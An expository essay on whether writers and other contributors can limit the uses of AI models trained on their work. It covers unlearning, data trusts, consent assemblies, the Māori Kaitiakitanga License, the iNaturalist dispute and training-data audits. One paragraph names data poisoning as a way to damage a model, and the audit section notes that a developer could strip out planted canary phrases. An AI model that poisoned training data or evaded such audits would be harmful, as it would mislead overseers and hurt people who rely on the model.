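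Ehmke and others answer that declining to restrict a use is also a moral choice. A programmer who could have forbidden a deportation agency from using her code can't simply say that tools are neutral when she learns that it does. This argument seems right for a program written for a specific job, but it is less convincing for a general component, such as one that sorts a list, because an agency could replace it in an afternoon.

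The pen argument doesn't apply directly to poems, since people don't run them as they run software. But a poem used as training data becomes a tiny part of a very general tool. A model that inherited every condition its contributors set would be harder to use than the computer with thousands of licenses. The free software reply is therefore a strong argument against giving contributors a veto. It is not an argument against letting people withhold their work, and Stallman never claimed that programmers have a duty to publish.

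### Taking a text out again

All these tools leave existing models as they are. Unlearning is meant to take a text out of a finished model.

The only certain way to remove a text's influence from a model is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version called SISA. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. To remove a text, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. This approach suits large language models poorly because their developers want every text to improve the same weights.

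Approximate methods start from the finished model. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, runs ordinary training backwards, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text:

new weights = old weights + (small step size × slope of the error on the poems)

If the developer does this for long, the model loses its ability to write. Most methods therefore limit how much the model can change, or train it at the same time on other text it should keep. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals when an unwanted topic comes up. Some developers instead filter the output, which hides a text without removing it from the model.

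Tests suggest that approximate methods also hide more knowledge than they remove. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearned models before and after *quantization*, a routine way to shrink a model by rounding its weights. With unlearning methods designed to preserve usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after rounding to four bits. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid it. Che and colleagues (2025) found that they could reverse leading methods with no more than 16 steps of further training.

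Leaving material out of training works much better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on biological weapons from the training data of several models, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject. In 2026, Ghosal and colleagues tested a design that gives each source its own neurons, which also has to be in place from the start. A contributor's objection is therefore most useful before training begins, when she is least likely to know what the model will do.

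Perfect unlearning would make the model behave exactly as if it had never seen the poems, but such a model would write the ministry's briefings just as well. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., December 2024) makes a related point about law and policy: removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it can't produce similar output from what remains.

Developers can aim unlearning at an ability instead of a text. Researchers have tried this with knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons or attack computer networks. A developer might do the same with the ability to choose military targets, but would have to suppress whatever supports it, including what the model learned from soldiers and historians who have no objection. This would probably also damage the model's grasp of military history and emergency medicine. The procedure would be the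 same whether or not the poet's work was ever in the corpus.

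## What would data trusts and contributor assemblies change?

A developer loses almost nothing when one contributor opts out. Several proposals would let contributors act together, either by authorizing someone to bargain over their data or by asking a sample of people to decide what companies may do with it.

### How a data trust works

Medieval landowners leaving on crusade sometimes put their land in someone else's name. If that person refused to give it back, the ordinary English courts offered no remedy, because he was now the legal owner. From the 14th century, another court, the court of equity, made such people keep their word. The arrangement became the *trust*, in which one person holds something but must manage it for the benefit of others.

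*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed trusts for personal data. Members place their legal rights over their data in the trust, such as the right to make a company erase the data or hand them over in a usable form. The data can stay where they are, and trustees exercise the rights for the beneficiaries, who are usually the members themselves.

The trustees owe the members undivided loyalty. They may draw a salary, but they can't profit from the trust or let another interest conflict with the members' interests. If a member sues, the trustees have to prove they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a company that makes money from people's data could not meet this standard, because it also owes a duty to its shareholders. A developer therefore couldn't be the trustee for its own contributors.

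A trust's duty of loyalty to its members doesn't automatically include a duty to follow their moral convictions. In the 1984 English case *Cowan v Scargill*, trustees from the miners' union refused to approve a pension investment plan unless it excluded foreign investments and industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled against them because trustees must normally put their own views aside and seek the best financial return. He accepted that if all the members strictly condemned armaments, for example, they might not benefit from money made by investing in them. A trust for pacifist writers should write a ban on military use into its terms, because its trustees might otherwise have a duty to accept a weapons maker's offer.

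Each trust sets its own terms. Some might require the trustees to consult members regularly, while others might leave most decisions to the trustees. People would join a trust whose terms they liked and could later switch to another. The old trust could ask companies to erase a departing member's data, but it couldn't remove the data's influence from a model already trained on it. Data about several people, such as recordings from a shared home, are also hard to divide when one of them leaves.

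Delacroix and Lawrence point out that European law let people authorize a nonprofit to bring complaints for them, but not to exercise their rights to access, move or erase their data. Legislators would have to change that before a data trust could exercise those rights for its members. Copyright is easier to put in a trust. Trusts already hold it routinely, so the pacifist poet could transfer hers to trustees now. But the trustees could bargain with it only if developers needed permission to train on her poems.

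### Many trusts or one

Delacroix and Lawrence want many competing trusts, whereas *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a single national one. The trust would scrape the web, gather ratings from crowd workers, and license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would go into funds for artists and others whose work developers rely on. The trust could also require audits of the models or limits on how people access them. A law might require developers to get the trust's permission before training commercial models on scraped data. Failing that, the trust could certify developers who used only its data, much as Fair Trade labels certify coffee.

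The national trust would have far more bargaining power because it would cover most of the web, which no developer could easily do without. A trust of 50,000 writers who each contributed 100,000 tokens would hold 5 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a corpus of 10 trillion, and a developer who disliked its terms could leave that archive out.

But the national trustees would manage the data for the public, not for the people who wrote it. If the writers' trust licensed the poet's work to a military supplier against its own terms, she could sue. The national trust could properly grant the same license if its trustees believed that a strong defense served the public. Chan and colleagues want the trust to help people have their data erased, so she might be able to withdraw her work. If she left it in, she would have only as much influence as any other citizen.

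Chan and colleagues worry that a government might pressure the trustees, for example to release data for an intelligence agency's model despite the privacy risks. They suggest making the trust as independent as a central bank and funding it partly from royalties. That would protect the trustees from this pressure, but it wouldn't help the poet if the trustees sincerely disagreed with her.

Foreign contributors would do worse. An American trust that scraped the web would collect Dutch blogs and Persian forums too, but its trustees would report to the American legislature. Someone like Floris De Hingh, the Dutch Pokémon Go player who objected to the war against Iran, would supply data to a trust that had no duty to him.

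With competing trusts, people who disagree about war can join different ones, so neither side has to outvote the other, but each trust has less power. Delacroix and Lawrence also accept that the law should sometimes override members' choices, for instance by making every trust share certain health data.

### Cooperatives, shares and strikes

A cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, lets people decide study by study whether to share their records, and its members also vote on how to run it. The main difference from a trust is that a majority of members can change a cooperative's policies. Members who joined because it refused military work could later be outvoted on that policy, while trustees must follow the trust's terms until someone changes them by the proper procedure.

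*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) suggests giving people a share of ownership, or a say in governance, in return for feedback or specialist data that improve a model. This would help Katie, the data labeler who balked at photographs of border crossings, by giving her a vote on what her labels were used for. It would do little for the poet, whose poems the developer already has. If contributors could sell their shares, investors might buy enough votes to reverse a policy the contributors had adopted.

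Huang and Siddarth also imagine artists who jointly train and govern their own image model. These artists could ban campaign posters without making a claim on anyone else, since the model would be theirs. However, a small group could rarely afford to train a capable model from scratch. It would probably adapt an existing one, already trained on pictures by millions of other people who would have no vote.

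Contributors can also pressure a company without owning any part of it. *From Clicks to Consensus* describes three tactics that Vincent and colleagues call *data leverage*. In a *data strike*, people withhold or delete their data. In *data poisoning*, they supply misleading data to damage a model. In *conscious data contribution*, they give their data to a company they prefer.

A data strike works badly if the company keeps copies. After Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or overwrote their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts. Poisoning the data is harder to undo, but it also harms people who have nothing to do with the dispute, such as a patient whose doctor relies on the model. Conscious contribution fits moral objections best because a pacifist can give her new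 work to a developer that turns down military customers. This rewards that developer but doesn't restrain others.

### Assemblies that give or refuse consent

*From Clicks to Consensus*, published in January 2026, proposes *consent assemblies*, in which randomly chosen people decide on behalf of everyone whether companies may use data for a given purpose. It adapts the citizens' assemblies that discussed abortion and same-sex marriage in Ireland.

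A regulator or company first submits a written request that explains the planned use and its likely effects. In a typical citizens' assembly, organizers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who accept, they draw 30 to 200 members by lottery so that the group matches the population in traits such as age and gender. A consent assembly might also balance people who care a lot about privacy with people who don't. Members question the companies and independent experts, then discuss the request in small groups and all together, usually with a neutral facilitator. Members can accept the request, reject it or accept it with conditions. The proposal suggests passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. If the technology or the law changes, a new group reconsiders the matter.

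In one invented example, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs that people have posted on several platforms. The main assembly includes people who never posted any, since they may appear in other people's pictures. A second assembly consists of women and racialized people, because AI systems have a history of harming them. The main assembly refuses because users who agreed to "sharing data with third parties" could not have foreseen generative AI. Since the outcome is invented, the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how a real assembly would vote.

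Members could express a moral objection as a condition, such as allowing the training only if nobody uses the model to choose targets for weapons. The 75% threshold could then produce a deadlock. Suppose 55 of 100 members want that condition, 30 would accept the training without it, and 15 would refuse altogether, so no option reaches 75. If the company needs the assembly's approval, the deadlock stops it, but if the assembly only advises, the company goes ahead. Real assemblies rarely deadlock. One study found that three-quarters of their proposals had the support of more than 90% of members. But members may drop the most divisive ideas, such as those about military work, before a final vote.

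Contributors would have no special standing in a consent assembly, because it represents everyone the data may affect. The poet could enter the lottery like her neighbor, but she would be very unlikely to be chosen. She could also opt out of the collective decision, though only for her own data.

### A license for the Māori language

Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used recordings like these, along with decades of archived radio, to build software that transcribes the language. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the software is 92% accurate and does better than similar attempts by large technology companies. Some of those companies had tried to buy the rights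 to the data, but Te Hiku refused, according to *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* (Gazibara).

Te Hiku Media wrote its own terms, the Kaitiakitanga License, whose name roughly means guardianship. It promises people who record themselves in its pronunciation app that it will use the data only for purposes that fit the license's values and help revive the Māori language. It also restricts how others use its models. Kukutai (2024) explains that the license for Te Hiku's programming interface, which lets outside software use its speech tools, forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora. Using Kaituhi, another of its tools, to build Māori datasets or language models also violates the license.

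Te Hiku is the clearest case of a data collective that sets terms on what people do with a model. An experiment by the Serpentine gallery in London came closer to a formal trust. In 2024 the gallery worked with 15 British choirs that had recorded singing for an AI artwork, and a trustee was to represent the singers in decisions about later uses of the recordings.

Te Hiku can impose its terms because it trained the models and outsiders must ask it for access. Nobody had to persuade a separate developer to honor the speakers' wishes, but the speakers still depend on Te Hiku, which can revise the agreement it calls a "living license." Its suppliers also set conditions. According to a release from the public broadcaster RNZ (2024), nobody should profit from access to recordings supplied to Te Hiku or reuse them beyond what the parties agreed.

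The license can't protect recordings that Te Hiku doesn't control. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model it released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku publicly criticized this. Its refusal to sell its own data had not stopped OpenAI from building a system that handles Māori.

### The naturalists who objected

iNaturalist is a nonprofit website where people post photographs of wild plants and animals and others identify the species. On June 10, 2025, it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to build generative AI tools that would explain how to tell similar species apart. The plan seemed to rely on comments that users had written while helping one another. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* describes the reaction. Many users objected to the energy, water and mining that AI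 requires. Others expected false tips or feared that the tools would devalue the work of professional taxonomists, and some said they would delete their accounts.

The environmental objection is a good example of a non-welfare interest, because a botanist who worries about mining in distant habitats isn't trying to protect herself. The grant set off the protest, although Loarie (2024), in *Search iNaturalist photos with text*, had said a year earlier that the organization was interested in models trained on users' images and remarks.

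iNaturalist apologized for communicating badly, said Google would get no special access to users' data, and promised to drop the tool if it proved unhelpful or too harmful to the environment. In updates that October and December, iNaturalist (2025) explained what it had done next. It first tried the idea on its own staff's comments, then asked experienced identifiers whether it could use theirs. The demonstration drew on 28 volunteers and four staff members, who had written about 1.27 million comments. After removing short or unsuitable ones, and species with too few comments or commenters, it had 44,049 comments on 173 species. It published tips for 150 of them, each with links to the original comments. It used an existing Google model, trained no new one, and kept the tips off the main site. It also published estimates of the energy and water used.

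The volunteers could say yes or no, and everyone else's comments stayed out by default. This was a good result for people who objected only to the use of their own words, but a defeat for those who thought iNaturalist shouldn't use generative AI at all, one of whom wrote, "please just stop with the ai". Other users were delighted, and one expected to write more useful comments now that people could find them.

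Users on iNaturalist's forum also argued about whether they could withdraw permission for this one use. One thought the terms of use were all or nothing, so anyone who disagreed should delete their account. The same user warned that deleting comments in bulk would ruin conversations for others. Another, who had watched the team present its work, guessed that the demonstration would never become a regular feature.

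The users had no trust, assembly or vote, but they had some influence because about 430,000 people help identify species on the site, which would be much less useful if they stopped. A developer that already has the poet's poems, by contrast, doesn't need her to write another. iNaturalist might also have started with a small demonstration anyway, so the protest may have changed less than it seems.

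### Asking the public instead

Developers have sometimes asked outsiders what rules models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution and trained a small experimental model on it. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias in tests. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to compare possible answers to contentious requests. It then checked their judgments against its Model Spec and adopted some of the changes they suggested.

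These exercises dealt with how a model should behave, whereas most proposals for trusts and assemblies deal with data. But both companies consulted people as members of the public, not as contributors. The poet might have taken part by chance, and her answers would have counted the same as anyone else's. The companies also wrote the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

For a general-purpose model, asking the public may come close to asking contributors, since a random sample will include many people who have posted something online. An inexpensive survey could test how close by asking people whether they had published writing or pictures online, then comparing the views of those who had and those who hadn't on military work. If the two groups agreed, a separate assembly of contributors would add little information, though it might still matter to people whose work a developer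 had taken without asking. An American panel would leave out the Iranian engineer whose forum posts helped a model learn Persian, but a worldwide panel might include someone like her.

### One objection, from vote to remedy

Suppose the poet joins the trust of 50,000 writers and proposes that no model trained on their archive should help choose targets for weapons.

Only 4,000 members vote, and 2,400 support her, a clear majority of the voters but less than 5% of the members. Low turnout is likely, since Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that many people would even join a trust without encouragement. They consider enrolling people by default, as some countries do with pensions, but warn that this would be paternalistic. Instead of holding a vote, the trust could do as the assemblies do and pay 100 randomly chosen members to study the question for a few weekends and decide. Their decision would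 probably reflect the membership better than a vote of the most committed 8%.

The trustees then write the ban into the license they offer developers. A developer that sells to a defense ministry might decline, because it can do without 0.05% of its corpus and has probably already copied most of the archive from the web. The trustees would have more to offer if members gave them new work before publishing it.

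A modular model like FlexOlmo might make a deal possible, because the trust's archive is large enough for its own module, which the developer could switch off for the ministry. The poet's work could then help a hospital without helping an army, though the rest of the model would still write the ministry's briefings.

The license also has to cover *synthetic data*, meaning text that a model generates for training other models. Otherwise the developer could use the licensed model to write millions of pages, train a second model on them and sell that one to the ministry. Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that synthetic data could weaken a trust's bargaining position, so they thought it might be best to set one up early.

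Next comes the *audit*. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret pairs of phrases in the data. If a model responds to the first phrase with the second, it has almost certainly trained on the trust's archive. This could expose a developer who used the archive without a license, though it might find and remove the phrases. A second method, called proof-of-learning, checks the training itself. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The trust picks some of the intervals and repeats the training:

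saved weights + training on the listed data ≈ next saved weights

If the results don't match, the developer may have used other data. Checking every interval would take as much computation as training the model again, and checking only a few might not catch a clever fake. The developer would also have to show its weights to the trust or to an outside inspector.

Even a perfect check of this kind shows only which data trained a model, not what a staff officer asked the model to do. An auditor would need the developer's customer records and request logs to find that out, and military users might well refuse access. The trust might have to settle for a yearly statement from an inspector with a security clearance.

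Suppose the inspector reports that the ministry has been choosing targets with the full model. The trust's best remedy is a court order to switch off the archive's module for the ministry, as the license requires. An ordinary model has no such module, and removing the archive would require expensive retraining, so the trust might have to accept money and withhold its members' future work. The license should set the sum in advance, because a judge would struggle to calculate damages for a pacifist's involvement in an air strike.

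The trustees may not want to enforce the license if royalties from this developer pay their salaries, and members may not find out about the breach for years. Chan and colleagues recommend strict rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of who funds the board, and regular oversight by independent organizations. The duty of loyalty would let members sue the trustees, but only if somebody noticed the problem and could afford a lawyer.

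None of this binds a developer that never signed the license. A court in the trust's country can remove a dishonest trustee, but it has little power over a foreign company with no business there. If that company has already copied the poems and releases its model for anyone to download, the ministry can run the model on its own computers, and the trust won't have a contract with anyone involved.
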